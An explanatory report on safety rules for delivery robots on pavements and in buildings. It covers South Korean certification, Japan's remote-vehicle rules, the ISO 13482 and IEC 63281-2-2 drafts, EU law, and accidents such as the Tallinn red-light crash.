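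The named items cover most of what a robot does on a pavement, but none refers specifically to reversing or to where a robot waits, which were the problems in Tempe and Pittsburgh. The obstacle test may include objects behind the robot, which would help with reversing. No test of a robot type could show that a robot will keep off a particular kerb ramp, because that depends on the operator's map.

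A certified robot's safety can depend on its map. Song (2024), in *Avoiding Obstacles and Slowing Down with 'AI Eyes'*, followed a certified Robotis GAEMI on a delivery in Seoul. With no obstacle in front of it, the robot stopped at a car park entrance to check for cars, because Robotis had recorded the entrance during a site survey. If the survey had missed the entrance, the robot would have had to detect any car coming out in time to avoid it.

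### The first certificates

Neubility and Robotis both announced their certificates on 31 January 2024, eleven weeks after the law took effect, and both have a claim to be first. Neubility had been running robots at 15 sites under trial exemptions, and its robots could now use pavements anywhere in the country. Woowa's Dilly became the sixth certified robot that August. According to Song, the six had an average maximum weight of about 94 kg, far below the 500 kg limit.

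A police official told Song that there had been no accidents since trials began in 2019, and that this seemed to demonstrate a minimum level of safety. Song also reports that GAEMI completed more than 2,400 deliveries without an accident between May and early July 2024. That is encouraging, but statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about one accident per 800 deliveries. Most of the trial years also came before the government let robots travel without an employee beside them, so they provide less evidence about the safety of unaccompanied robots.

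### How tests became limits for Hyundai's MobED Pro

On 22 June 2026, KIRIA certified Hyundai's MobED Pro, a four-wheeled transport robot that uses lidar and cameras. *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) gives the robot's registered values and conditions of use.

| Registered value or condition | Consequence on a route |
|---|---|
| 75 cm wide | Fits the 80 cm limit, but leaves only 7.5 cm on each side of a 90 cm doorway |
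| Maximum weight 132.5 kg, payload up to 49 kg | The operator has to check the load before each trip |
| Top speed 10 km/h | Stops in about 2.8 m on level ground in the base case |
| Slopes up to 10 degrees, at no more than 5.86 km/h | The robot has to slow down before a slope and avoid steeper ones |
| No use of pedestrian crossings | The route cannot cross a road at one |
| Remote control by short-range radio only | An operator has to stay within sight |

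The speed limit of 5.86 km/h on slopes is probably a measured result, since a designer would be more likely to choose a round number. Stopping distances support having a limit. With the base-case brakes, a robot going down a 10-degree slope at 10 km/h would need about 14 metres to stop, because gravity cancels most of the braking. At 5.86 km/h it would need about 5 metres. MobED Pro's own brakes may be stronger, which would shorten both distances.

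A KIRIA official told Shin that the certificate does not allow the robot to use crossings because Hyundai applied without the crossing test. Asia Economy reported in 2024 that a robot must meet all 16 criteria, but Hyundai's case shows that a company can leave out at least one test and accept a narrower certificate.

Allowing a robot to do only what someone has tested is a sensible way to set its operational design domain. As a result, two robots with the same certification can have very different permissions. A building manager who learns only that MobED Pro is "certified" might send it to building B across a road it isn't permitted to cross.

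The line-of-sight condition improves safety because someone who can see the robot can usually reach it quickly if it stops in a bad place. But that person cannot look after robots on several streets, which removes much of the saving from automation. Shin expects the first uses to be in factories, campuses, parks and resorts, where staff are already nearby. If the operator relied on the same radio indoors, someone would have to ride in the lift with the robot.

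### Changes in 2025 and 2026

After its latest amendment, on 1 October 2025, the Act still has separate articles on certification, its revocation and compulsory insurance, according to the contents list from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025). On 3 September 2026, Han Byung-do, floor leader of the Democratic Party, introduced a special bill on mobile robots that would cover trials, commercial use and safety management in one law, according to Edaily's *"일상의 이동로봇, 상용화·안전 통합 지원"…한병도, '로봇특별법' 발의* (2026).

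The present certification tests are poorly suited to robots with legs. 방 (2026), in *마음AI, 4족보행 로봇 보행자도로 순찰 규제특례 심의*, explains that the certification assumes wheels, whereas a four-legged robot constantly changes its posture and its points of contact with the ground. It can topple, slip or strike someone with a leg as it walks. Maum AI has therefore applied under the old exemption scheme, which is still the route for machines that the standard tests do not fit, to run a trial of six four-legged patrol robots on riverside paths and in parks in Cheonan. A government committee considered the request on 13 October 2026, and the trial depends on its approval and conditions.

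### Japan's rules for remotely operated small vehicles

An amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act that took effect on 1 April 2023 created a category called the "remotely operated small vehicle". Under the Act and its regulations, such a robot may be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, may travel at up to 6 km/h, and must have an emergency stop device. It follows the rules for pedestrians and must give way to people on foot.

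The company using the robot must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The person controlling the robot remotely must do so reliably and without endangering others. Robots outside the category cannot use this simpler procedure. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) told officers in *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いについて* that trials of such robots would still need a road-use permit.

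Much of the safety in Japan's system comes from its 6 km/h speed limit. At that speed, a robot needs 1.2 metres to stop in the base case, about a fifth of the distance it needs at South Korea's maximum of 15 km/h. Japan's size and speed limits would exclude MobED Pro, which is 5 cm too wide and has too high a registered top speed.

Technical checks come mainly from the industry. According to *安全確保のための業界基準の策定*, an outline of the planned standard on the website of Japan's economy ministry, earlier trial robots had to meet safety rules for mopeds, with some relaxations, and the conditions of their road-use permits. The amendment would take small, slow robots out of vehicle law, so the industry planned to carry those requirements into its own standard and add new ones for remote monitoring and control. The standard would cover the robot, the remote system, its operators and security, with a certification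 scheme to check compliance. Separate guidelines would cover emergencies and insurance.

Including remote operators is a strength, because they handle the situations the robot cannot. A weakness is that the companies with the most to gain from easy approval also help to write the tests. The outline included a plan to align the standard with the work of the IEC committee on e-transporters, which produced the draft for cargo robots. This alignment could bring in some outside scrutiny.

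Japan has since revised the rules for trials that need a permit. *自動運転等の公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いの改正について* (Hiroshima Prefectural Police, 2024) replaced the force's 2023 instructions after the National Police Agency updated its criteria for automated vehicles on public roads.

### The two systems compared

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Safety certificate for the robot | Notification by the company that uses it |
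| Who checks the technology | KIRIA, which the government designated | Mainly an industry scheme |
| Main limits | 500 kg, 80 cm wide, 5 to 15 km/h by weight | 120 × 70 × 120 cm, 6 km/h |
| Who answers for the robot | The operator, who must have insurance | The company that uses it and the person at the controls |
| Doors, corridors and lifts | Outside the pavement certificate | Outside the road traffic rules |

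Pedestrian status does not make the robot responsible for anything. After an accident in South Korea, Lim explains, investigators can determine negligence, and the injured person can claim on the insurance or the person responsible can be punished. Song says that under Neubility's procedure, the control centre speaks to the injured person through the robot's audio system and then sends a team to move the robot.

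The last row of the table matters most for a trip between floors and buildings. In South Korea, KIRIA assesses pavement robots and lift-riding robots under separate schemes. A robot could pass both without anyone testing it on the few metres between the street and the lobby, where the lighting and the robot's position and grip change. KIRIA would be well placed to add that test, since it already has the robot and both sets of results.

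Even outdoors, a national certificate may not allow robots on every path. Seoul had to plan a change to its own park ordinance before robots could patrol and clean in Hangang Park, according to Asia Economy's *'Autonomous Robots' to Operate in Hangang Park... Seoul to Further Ease Regulations*.

### Do the rules slow deployment?

Companies and their supporters have complained about delay throughout. In 2022, the member behind the lighter-robot bill argued that South Korea was reforming more slowly than the United States, Japan and the European Union. In November 2026, *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'* (이, 2026) reported criticism that ministries were regulating robots inconsistently, and concern about the burden of certification and liability after accidents.

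Privacy rules are another grievance. *AI·로봇 혁신 막는 낡은 규제… 글로벌 경쟁 뒤처진다* (이, 2026) reports a developer's complaint that makers of self-driving vehicles may train AI on original footage, while robot makers have to blur the pictures and alter the voices. The developer was talking about care and guide robots, which need to read faces, but pavement robots also learn from video. In January 2024, Neubility obtained an exemption to use original footage, on condition that it protected personal information. Some conditions are reasonable, because the passers-by in that footage never agreed to appear in it.

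Regulators give safety as their main reason. South Korea told the World Trade Organization that its certification was meant to protect human health or safety, according to TBT WTO Indonesia's *Public Notice on Enactment Proposal for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*. The Hiroshima police argue that they need to set conditions to suit each trial because a trial puts a machine on the road before anyone has fully established that it is safe.

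The South Korean evidence does not suggest that certification causes long delays for ordinary wheeled robots. Two companies had certificates within eleven weeks of the new law. Woowa's latest Dilly had its certificate by late July 2026 (현, 2026, *배민, 새 로봇 인증 취득해 다음달 출격…자율주행 배달 성능도 UP*), and Woowa launched it on 3 August. But these companies had years of trial experience, and a newcomer might take much longer. The complaint about delays is stronger for four-legged robots, whose makers cannot simply take the existing tests. According to Newspim's *"규제 문턱 낮추고 예산 늘리고"…로봇 中企, 제도 수혜 본격화* (2026), the industry ministry has already eased other rules that kept four-legged robots and mobile humanoids out of workplaces. On the pavement, they still need tests for falling and foot placement.

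## Product safety standards, 2014 to 2026

A South Korean certificate does not help a maker sell the same robot in Germany or the United States. Makers therefore also use international product standards, which describe how to design and test a type of machine. These standards are usually voluntary, but they carry more weight when a law refers to them, a buyer writes them into a contract, or a court asks what a careful maker would have done.

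The two standards that matter most for travel between buildings were still drafts in spring 2026. One is ISO's revision of its standard for robots that serve people, and the other is a new IEC standard for driverless delivery vehicles.

### The 2014 standard for personal care robots

ISO published the first edition of ISO 13482 in February 2014, under the title *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. It covers three types of robot: mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry; physical assistant robots, which support a person's own movements; and robots that carry people. A hotel delivery robot is similar enough to a mobile servant robot that its maker can use the standard.

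A care robot usually works for a few people who know it, in rooms its maker can describe in advance, whereas most people near a delivery robot are third parties. A maker who applied the 2014 edition to a delivery robot had to work out much of the risk assessment alone, including the risks at lifts and road crossings.

Until ISO publishes the replacement, a claim of conformity with "ISO 13482" in a brochure can only refer to this edition. A building owner should ask which edition the maker applied and for what intended use.

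### A wider standard for service robots

The second edition covers service robots for personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or attached to the body. ISO has removed the clauses on robots that carry people and added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and lifts.

The new scope still has limits that matter for delivery fleets. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, robots that count as medical devices, and driverless industrial trucks, which have their own standard. A heavy hospital cart could fall into the last group. The scope mainly covers human safety, so it again largely omits harm to animals, such as a dog on a lead. It also does not apply to robots made before its publication date, including those already on the streets.

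ISO sorts its safety standards into three types. Type A sets general principles, as ISO 12100 does for risk assessment. Type B deals with one aspect of safety across many machines, as ISO 13849-1 does for control systems. Type C covers a particular class of machine, as ISO 13482 does for service robots. Where ISO 13482 differs from a type-A or type-B standard, its provisions take precedence.

For most hazards, the draft follows the three-step method of ISO 12100 and adds verification and validation. Verification means checking that the robot meets its specification, and validation means checking that a robot built to that specification is safe in its intended use.

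ISO's list of clauses includes several that bear directly on the accidents and failures in earlier sections:

- **Autonomous decisions and actions (4.12).** The choice of where to wait, as on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh, belongs here.
- **Localisation and navigation (4.15).** A match with the wrong lobby or floor is a hazard of this kind.
- **Object and surface sensing (6.6).** The draft treats the detection of objects and the detection of the travel surface as separate subjects. The downward steps that the robot in Munich could not detect fall under the second.
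- **Stopping (6.2).** This clause covers stopping functions and braking, and an annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance.

The foreword does not list the clauses on decisions and localisation among the main changes, which suggests that they develop earlier material. Each clause covers design, safeguards, user information and testing in about a page. The annex on how well safety functions must perform is 17 pages long and normative, so makers must follow it to claim conformity.

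Page counts are a crude measure, but the imbalance fits the state of the field. Engineers have decades of data on how relays, sensors and brakes fail, but no comparable way to calculate how often a robot will choose a bad place to wait. A standard can require makers to consider that hazard, but they still have to invent most of the tests.

The performance level that a safety function needs depends partly on who is nearby. A footnote in ISO's draft applies this to two of the standards it cites, including one that uses the approach speed of parts of the human body to position safeguards. Anyone using their figures must consider whether the figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially elderly people and children". The toddler in the Stanford Shopping Center was not an intended user of the K5, so a careful maker should apply the footnote to everyone the robot might meet.

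Some of the draft's definitions also suit a travelling robot. A speed can be hazardous in absolute terms or relative to something else, so the definition can account for a person walking towards the robot. A surface condition is hazardous if it creates an unacceptable risk, for example by making the robot slip or roll over. Wet wheels on a polished lobby floor would qualify if the robot could no longer stop in time.

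The draft also addresses some fleet hazards, with separate provisions for one command device that controls several robots and for several devices that control one robot. A remote operator may send a command to the wrong robot, or two people may give the same robot conflicting commands, neither of which can happen with a single robot and a single handset. These provisions concern the controls, so meeting them does not show that the operator has enough time to attend to every robot.

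ISO has been slow to finish the standard. Countries finished voting on the draft in November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. A European catalogue gave 22 March 2026 as the publication date, but ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026 and does not appear to have published it since.

### A standard for driverless delivery vehicles

IEC 63281-2-2 covers vehicles that deliver cargo with no driver on board. The sender or recipient must load and unload the vehicle while it stands still. The standard excludes vehicles that load or unload themselves. IEC also warns that dangerous cargo, such as biohazardous materials or opioids like morphine, may need additional rules, so a hospital that sends medicines by robot may need to consider risks other than collisions.

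The draft puts the operational design domain, and its relation to scenarios, before the risk assessment. An annex groups the features of a domain under three headings:

| Heading | What it could include on the example trip |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Path width, junctions, crossings, the automatic door into building B |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, ice, darkness, low sun |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, other robots |

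The draft's own illustrations include road shapes, junctions, crossings and automatic entrance doors, and the rest of the right-hand column applies the headings to the trip. This is a better starting point than a list of component tests, because a maker who leaves out rain has to admit that the robot is not for use in rain.

The maker still chooses how broad the domain is. A narrow domain makes the vehicle easier to test but less useful. The fleet operator then has to check the weather and the route before each trip to keep the vehicle within the domain. If the domain includes automatic doors but the test used a wide door in a dry hall, the certificate may cover conditions that the test did not include.

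IEC also classifies these vehicles partly by how closely people monitor them. That makes sense because an employee walking behind a robot is a safeguard. A fleet operator who removes the employee may move the vehicle into a different class, and should then check whether the original tests still apply.

Several of the draft's provisions address physical details of past accidents. It sets requirements for wheel guards and foot protection, and an annex shows a foot-shaped gauge for checking clearances. Such a check could have helped settle whether the K5 could roll over a toddler's foot. How well it protects children depends on the gauge's size, because a child's shoe can fit into a gap that keeps out an adult's.

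Reversing is a separate operational mode, so a maker can set specific conditions for it. A general test of stopping for obstacles ahead would have missed the problem in Tempe.

National committees voted on the draft of IEC 63281-2-2 until 18 April 2025, and on 23 May IEC approved the text for registration as a final draft. A German consultation ran until 3 December 2025. The European catalogue entry for IEC's draft gave 18 August 2026 as the publication date, but this was a forecast. Before accepting a claim that a robot "meets IEC 63281-2-2", a buyer should check IEC's catalogue and ask whether the maker used the 2025 draft or a later text.

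### From kinetic energy to a required safety level

IEC's draft bases the required reliability of a robot's safety functions on how hard the robot can hit someone. A chart assigns an injury level to each combination of speed and mass. The draft also sets out which injury levels it permits and how to determine the probability of a collision. A table gives the level of functional safety required for each level of kinetic energy. The maker must then build each collision avoidance function, such as detecting a person or braking, to the performance level it needs.

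The principle is sound. If a brake failure on a light, slow robot would cause a bruise, its brakes do not need to be as reliable as those on a machine that could break a leg. The principle also encourages safer design, because a maker can reduce the robot's energy instead of adding more reliable electronics.

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, or E = ½mv². A 66 kg robot at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) has ½ × 66 × 1.67², or about 92 joules. Hyundai's MobED Pro, at its registered maximum weight of 132.5 kg and its top speed of 10 km/h (2.78 m/s), has about 511 joules.

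| Mass | At 6 km/h | At 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 66 kg | 92 J | 255 J |
| 132.5 kg | 184 J | 511 J |

The heavier robot has twice the mass, which doubles its kinetic energy. The higher speed multiplies the energy by another 2.8. At 30 km/h, the upper end of the range that IEC mentions, the 66 kg robot would have about 2,300 joules, 25 times as much as at 6 km/h.

The IEC's free preview shows the titles of the tables but not their values, so readers can't tell whether 92 and 511 joules require different performance levels. A city that wants to base a permit condition on those levels has to buy the full text, and so do residents who want to check the condition.

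Energy also leaves out much of what decides how badly a collision hurts. One missing factor is whether the person can move. If a robot of mass m hits a free-standing person of mass M and the two move on together, the energy that goes into deforming the robot and the person is:

E_c = ½ × mM/(m + M) × v²

When a 132.5 kg robot travelling at 10 km/h hits a free-standing 65 kg adult, the robot and the person absorb about 168 of its 511 joules. The rest remains as movement, and the adult moves off at 6.7 km/h. If the adult is standing against the wall of a lift, the robot, the wall and the person have to absorb almost all of the 511 joules, so the collision can do about three times as much crushing.

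Two robots that hit a person with the same energy can cause very different injuries, depending on their shape and padding. As a simplified example, suppose the robot's front and the person's body absorb those 168 joules by compressing 2 cm in total as the two reach the same speed. The average force is then 8,400 newtons. Soft padding that increases the distance to 10 cm reduces the force to about 1,700 newtons. The pressure is 17 newtons per square centimetre if that force is spread over 100 square centimetres, but 50 times as high if it is concentrated on a corner with a contact area of 2 square centimetres.

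The formula leaves out the second impact, when the person hits the ground. In the earlier example, a 65 kg person falling over released about 510 joules, which is as much as the heavier robot's kinetic energy and more than five times the lighter robot's. The formula also leaves out any force from the motors after contact, which was the main danger with the K5.

Kinetic energy is therefore a reasonable way to sort robots, but a low value is weak evidence that a robot is harmless. Makers should also test the robot's front, its pushing force and its effect on a person's balance. A robot one joule below a threshold is practically as dangerous as one just above it, and makers have an incentive to stay just below any threshold, as South Korea's 100 kg weight limit for faster robots has shown.

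No performance level corrects a bad decision by the software, and the IEC draft covers such decisions in a clause of less than a page.

### Where the two drafts meet

ISO's draft excludes autonomous cargo e-transporters covered by IEC 63281-2-2 and sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic. IEC 63281-2-2, *Safety requirements and test methods for autonomous cargo e-transporters* (2025), covers public roads and public access spaces such as large shopping malls, airports and the corridors of big buildings. A cargo robot that works indoors can therefore fall under the IEC standard rather than ISO's.

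The table applies each draft to the example trip, as if the robot came under that draft alone.

| Part of the trip | Under the ISO draft | Under the IEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in building A | Covered | Covered if the lobby counts as a public access space |
| Automatic doors | Covered by the general clauses | Named as a feature of the operational design domain |
| Path | Covered up to 20 km/h, but without traffic requirements | Covered |
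| Road crossing | No requirements for road traffic | Covered, with crossings among the features of the domain |
| Lift in building B | Covered by a clause on lifts | No separate clause on lifts |
| Fifth-floor corridor | Covered | Probably covered in a big public building, less clearly on a tenant's private floor |

Neither draft fully covers a trip that includes both streets and lifts. The ISO draft covers lifts but not traffic, while the IEC draft covers traffic but has no clause of its own on lifts. A maker cannot simply combine them, because a robot that counts as a cargo e-transporter generally falls outside the ISO standard. The ISO lift clause could therefore stop applying to a robot that rides lifts because it also crosses streets.

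ISO's standard applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them falls within the standard's scope. A robot that both delivers parcels and guides visitors would therefore come under IEC's standard and ISO's, including ISO's lift clause. A robot that only delivers parcels would not clearly qualify for ISO's standard, although it rides the same lift with the same people.

Another gap affects robots that unload themselves. They do not fit IEC's definition, so they fall back under ISO's standard, which has no traffic requirements. Adding a small conveyor to push parcels into a locker could therefore change which standard applies when the robot crosses a road, even though the conveyor plays no part in the crossing.

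The maker first states what the robot is for and where it may run, and chooses a standard. A testing laboratory then assesses the robot against that standard. The laboratory or a regulator can object that the standard does not fit, but a buyer may see only the certificate. The owner of building B and the city can ask for more. The simplest solution would be a contract that requires the maker to meet IEC's requirements outdoors and ISO's on lifts, even where a standard's scope excludes that use. A maker can follow a clause that does not formally apply.

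ISO is aware of the problem, and its draft refers to a technical report, ISO/TR 23482-2, for guidance on gaps and overlaps with standards for similar products. But the two drafts also refer to each other, which could cause problems. IEC's draft cites the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, and under its rule for dated references, only that edition applies, so IEC's standard could keep citing an edition that ISO has replaced. If ISO publishes first, its exclusion will refer to a standard that does not yet exist, and makers of delivery robots could argue that their robots fall under either standard.

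### Other standards for robots in public

UL 3300, from the American safety standards organisation UL, covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, presents it as a North American requirement alongside the European version of ISO 13482. A maker that sells the same robot in Chicago and Hamburg may therefore need two sets of tests. UL 3300 mainly adds a route to product certification that North American buyers recognise. It does not replace the state laws on delivery devices.

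The ISO 4448 series deals with shared pavements rather than individual products. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) gives an overview of automated machines that share kerbsides and paths with people. It includes machines that carry goods or people, move on wheels or legs, and operate under various degrees of remote control. This range is relevant to cities that have to fit delivery robots, wheelchairs and scooters onto one pavement.

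Part 1 is an ISO technical report, which provides information, not requirements, so no robot can conform to it. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 2*, also a technical report, will describe operational concepts. It was a working draft when comments closed in November 2025. The two parts may help a city and an operator discuss kerb space in the same terms, but they cannot show whether a particular robot is safe there.

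ISO has also started drafting requirements common to industrial and service robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874) was a working draft in April 2026. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes or restricts the public, whereas people of any age or ability may use a service robot. A delivery robot that travels from a warehouse to a family's front door leaves the industrial environment partway through its trip. But the draft excludes robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so it would not close the gap in safety standards between the street and the lift for those robots.

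| Document | Latest status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published | Requirements for personal care robots |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft, June 2026 | A wider range of service robots, lifts and cybersecurity |
| IEC 63281-2-2 | Approved for final draft, May 2025; later publication unconfirmed | Delivery vehicles on streets and in public buildings |
| UL 3300 | Published | A route to North American certification |
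| ISO 4448, part 1 | Published, August 2024 | An overview of shared kerbs and paths |
| ISO 4448, part 2 | Working draft, November 2025 | Operational concepts |
| ISO 25874 | Working draft, April 2026 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots |

All of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Even the "shall" requirements in ISO's draft apply only to those who want to claim conformity with the standard.

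### The European Union's binding rules

By law, makers must comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation before they sell a machine in the EU or put one into service. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The regulation covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, which had changed greatly since the directive.

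Murphy (2026) notes in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* that a regulation applies directly, whereas a directive works through national laws. A maker will therefore face the same text in every member state. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland's trade rules. The regulation covers machine safety but not access to the pavement, so a compliant robot may still need a city's permission.

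The regulation adds rules on supervising autonomous mobile machines. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry group CEMA, describes a supervisor who monitors the machine while it runs by itself. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. Although CEMA had fields in mind, a delivery fleet's remote operator does much the same job.

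On a pavement, restarting a delivery robot takes more care than stopping it, because a crowd may gather around the stopped robot, whereas a field is usually empty when a machine stops there. Before restarting the robot, the supervisor needs a clear view of the space on every side, including close to the wheels.

If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EU law calls this a presumption of conformity, and it saves the maker much of the work of proving compliance point by point. ISO's draft has one annex that relates its clauses to the old directive and another that relates them to the new regulation. The regulation will apply even if the standard is late, so a maker without a suitable standard in January 2027 will have to show by other means, starting with its own risk assessment,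 that the robot meets the essential requirements.

A camera system that detects people and triggers the brakes could have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 to remove this overlap. According to EUROGIP, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

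That could leave about a year and a half in which the new regulation applies without those detailed requirements. Meanwhile, makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant parts of the Machinery Regulation. The general health and safety requirements still apply, so a maker cannot use the missing AI rules to excuse a robot that fails to detect people.

Trade unions doubt that standards are enough to protect workers. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) argues that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. It also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. In its example, a forklift's automatic brakes fail when a worker steps out from behind boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors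 or the training data were at fault.

That argument is about workers, but it applies at least as strongly to passers-by, who have no safety representative and usually no access to the maker. The dispute over the robot in Tempe depends on the same kind of evidence. Detailed rules would help most with failures like this, where the brakes work but the software does not detect the person. Building owners and cities do not have to wait until 2028 for such rules. They can require the fleet operator, by contract or permit, to keep the sensor data and commands from every collision and give them to an independent investigator.

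## City fleets, their accidents and the cities' response

In 2025 and 2026, delivery companies put many more robots on city pavements, where no single landowner controls the route and most passers-by are not customers. Serve began 2025 with about 100 robots and announced its 2,000th that December. Coco, another American company, runs robots in Los Angeles, Chicago and Miami, and Avride delivers Uber Eats orders in cities such as Austin and Dallas.

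Starship had completed more than 9 million deliveries in seven countries by December 2025, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). Its total was 3 million in February 2022, so it averaged over 4,000 deliveries a day between those dates. Under the partnership, its robots will deliver for Uber Eats in several markets.

Such partnerships can make it harder for a passer-by to work out who is responsible for a robot. The customer may order from one company, while a second runs the robot and a third prepares the meal. Under ISO 31101, one service provider keeps overall responsibility, but a pedestrian blocked by the robot may see only the brand on its side.

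### From West Hollywood to Jersey City

In 2025, a delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user on a pavement in West Hollywood, California, much as one had in Pittsburgh six years earlier.

In January 2026, a Coco robot broke down on railway tracks in Miami, and a train hit it. A working robot clears a track in a few seconds, so the danger might seem small in a risk assessment based on normal operation. But a robot that breaks down stays on the track until someone removes it, and an approaching train may need hundreds of metres to stop. The surest remedy is to plan routes that avoid level crossings, even if that makes some deliveries longer.

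In March 2026, two bus shelters in Chicago were damaged in robot collisions. Serve's robot hit the glass despite having three sensor systems. Glass is hard to detect with any sensor that relies on light. When a lidar beam meets a clean pane head-on, each surface reflects only about 4% of the light, and most of the rest passes through to the wall behind the shelter. The sensor can then measure the distance to the wall instead of the glass. If the beam meets the pane at an angle, the glass reflects that small share of light away from the sensor.

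Cameras have a similar weakness. A pair of cameras estimates distance by matching details between their images, and when they face clean glass, most of those details belong to the street behind it. An infrared depth camera also depends on light reflecting back from the surface in front of it.

Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three systems misses one glass pane in ten. All three will miss the same pane only once in a thousand if their misses are independent, but may do so once in ten if clean glass defeats them all in the same way. Ultrasonic sensors are useful because glass reflects sound strongly, although they have a short range and can lose the echo from a pane at an angle.

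Bus shelters also don't move, so an operator can mark each one on the map as a solid object. The map would not show a new shelter or an open glass door, so the robot should slow down wherever it detects a metal frame that could hold glass.

A cyclist in Jersey City was injured in an accident with a delivery robot and sued. In a crash between a bicycle and a slow robot, most of the energy usually comes from the bicycle. A rider and bicycle weighing 85 kg together carry about 1,300 joules at 20 km/h, more than 20 times as much as an empty Starship robot at full speed. Even a stationary robot in a cycle lane can throw off a rider who hits it after dark. Lights, a tall flag and predictable movements could therefore protect cyclists better than a lower top speed.

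### A cluster on a Chicago pavement

On 31 August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed several Coco robots crowded together on the pavement. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports Coco's explanation that a deployment error caused several robots to change route at once as they were leaving their station to start the day. Coco apologised for the inconvenience.

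The hazard in that cluster came from the instructions to the fleet, so testing one robot alone on an empty pavement would not have revealed it. Every robot could have passed a test of its brakes, sensors and speed control.

The number of robots matters because pavement width is limited. American accessibility guidelines for public streets call for a continuous clear width of 48 inches (1.2 metres). On a pavement 1.8 metres wide, one robot 60 cm wide leaves exactly 1.2 metres if it keeps to the edge. Two robots side by side leave 60 cm, which is too narrow for many wheelchairs.

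A fleet manager can prevent this by limiting how many robots may occupy each stretch of pavement and holding the rest at their station. It also needs to limit sudden changes. If a street closes and 20 robots choose the same detour, they may block the pavement even though each route is sensible on its own.

### The red light in Tallinn

The accident with the most reported injuries happened in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, when a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on red where Luise and Tehnika streets meet. According to Tallinn Transport, the city's bus company, a bus driver and other road users noticed the robot approaching, and standing passengers fell when the driver braked sharply. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) gives this account, summarising reports by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR.

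The bus still hit the robot and pushed it across the road, and its camera recorded the collision, according to *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026). Tallinn Transport said up to nine passengers were injured. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) overstates this as "at least nine". The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, classes the harm as minor injury in its entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. That grade rests on press reports, because the register had linked no police, regulatory or court document to the case.

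The robot worked for Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company. Kaper calls it Bolt's robot and describes Starship as its developer, but The Machine Record lists Starship as the operator. This difference could affect who is held responsible for the trip, although Starship gave the public explanation.

#### Why the robot crossed on red

凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) gives the most detailed report of the causes named by Starship's operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo. He said that it was dark and that an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light interfered with the robot's reading of the signal. He said different signals also lined up from the robot's position, which made the right one harder to identify. He added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship would fix it.

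These causes call for different remedies. The robot should detect a faulty sensor and refuse to cross. But it can confuse one light with another even when every component works, and it may then have no warning that its reading is wrong, just as it has none when it matches a lobby to the wrong building.

A small error in aim could make a robot confuse two traffic signals. Software can use a map to predict where a particular light should appear in the camera image. Across a road 12 metres wide, an error of one degree shifts the predicted point by 21 cm, about the width of a signal lamp, so the software could read a green light for vehicles instead of the red one for pedestrians. Starship has not described its fault in that detail, but any robot that finds traffic lights by camera has to guard against this error.

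The clock change may also have mattered. Estonia had put its clocks back the day before the accident, which moved the evening rush hour from dusk into darkness. A week earlier, the sun was just setting in Tallinn at 6 p.m., but by 6 p.m. on the day of the accident it had been down for more than an hour. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the accident, but an operator could reasonably recheck its busiest crossings at night before the clocks change.

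Starship's explanation covers the traffic light but not why the robot did not stop for the bus. Stopping for traffic is the second protection on any crossing, and a pedestrian who misreads a signal still looks for vehicles. At 6.4 km/h, a Starship robot takes about 4 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide, and a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 44 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect vehicles at least that far away, in the dark, and judge whether they will stop. If it cannot do so at a particular junction, its only protection is the signal, and the operator should find another route.

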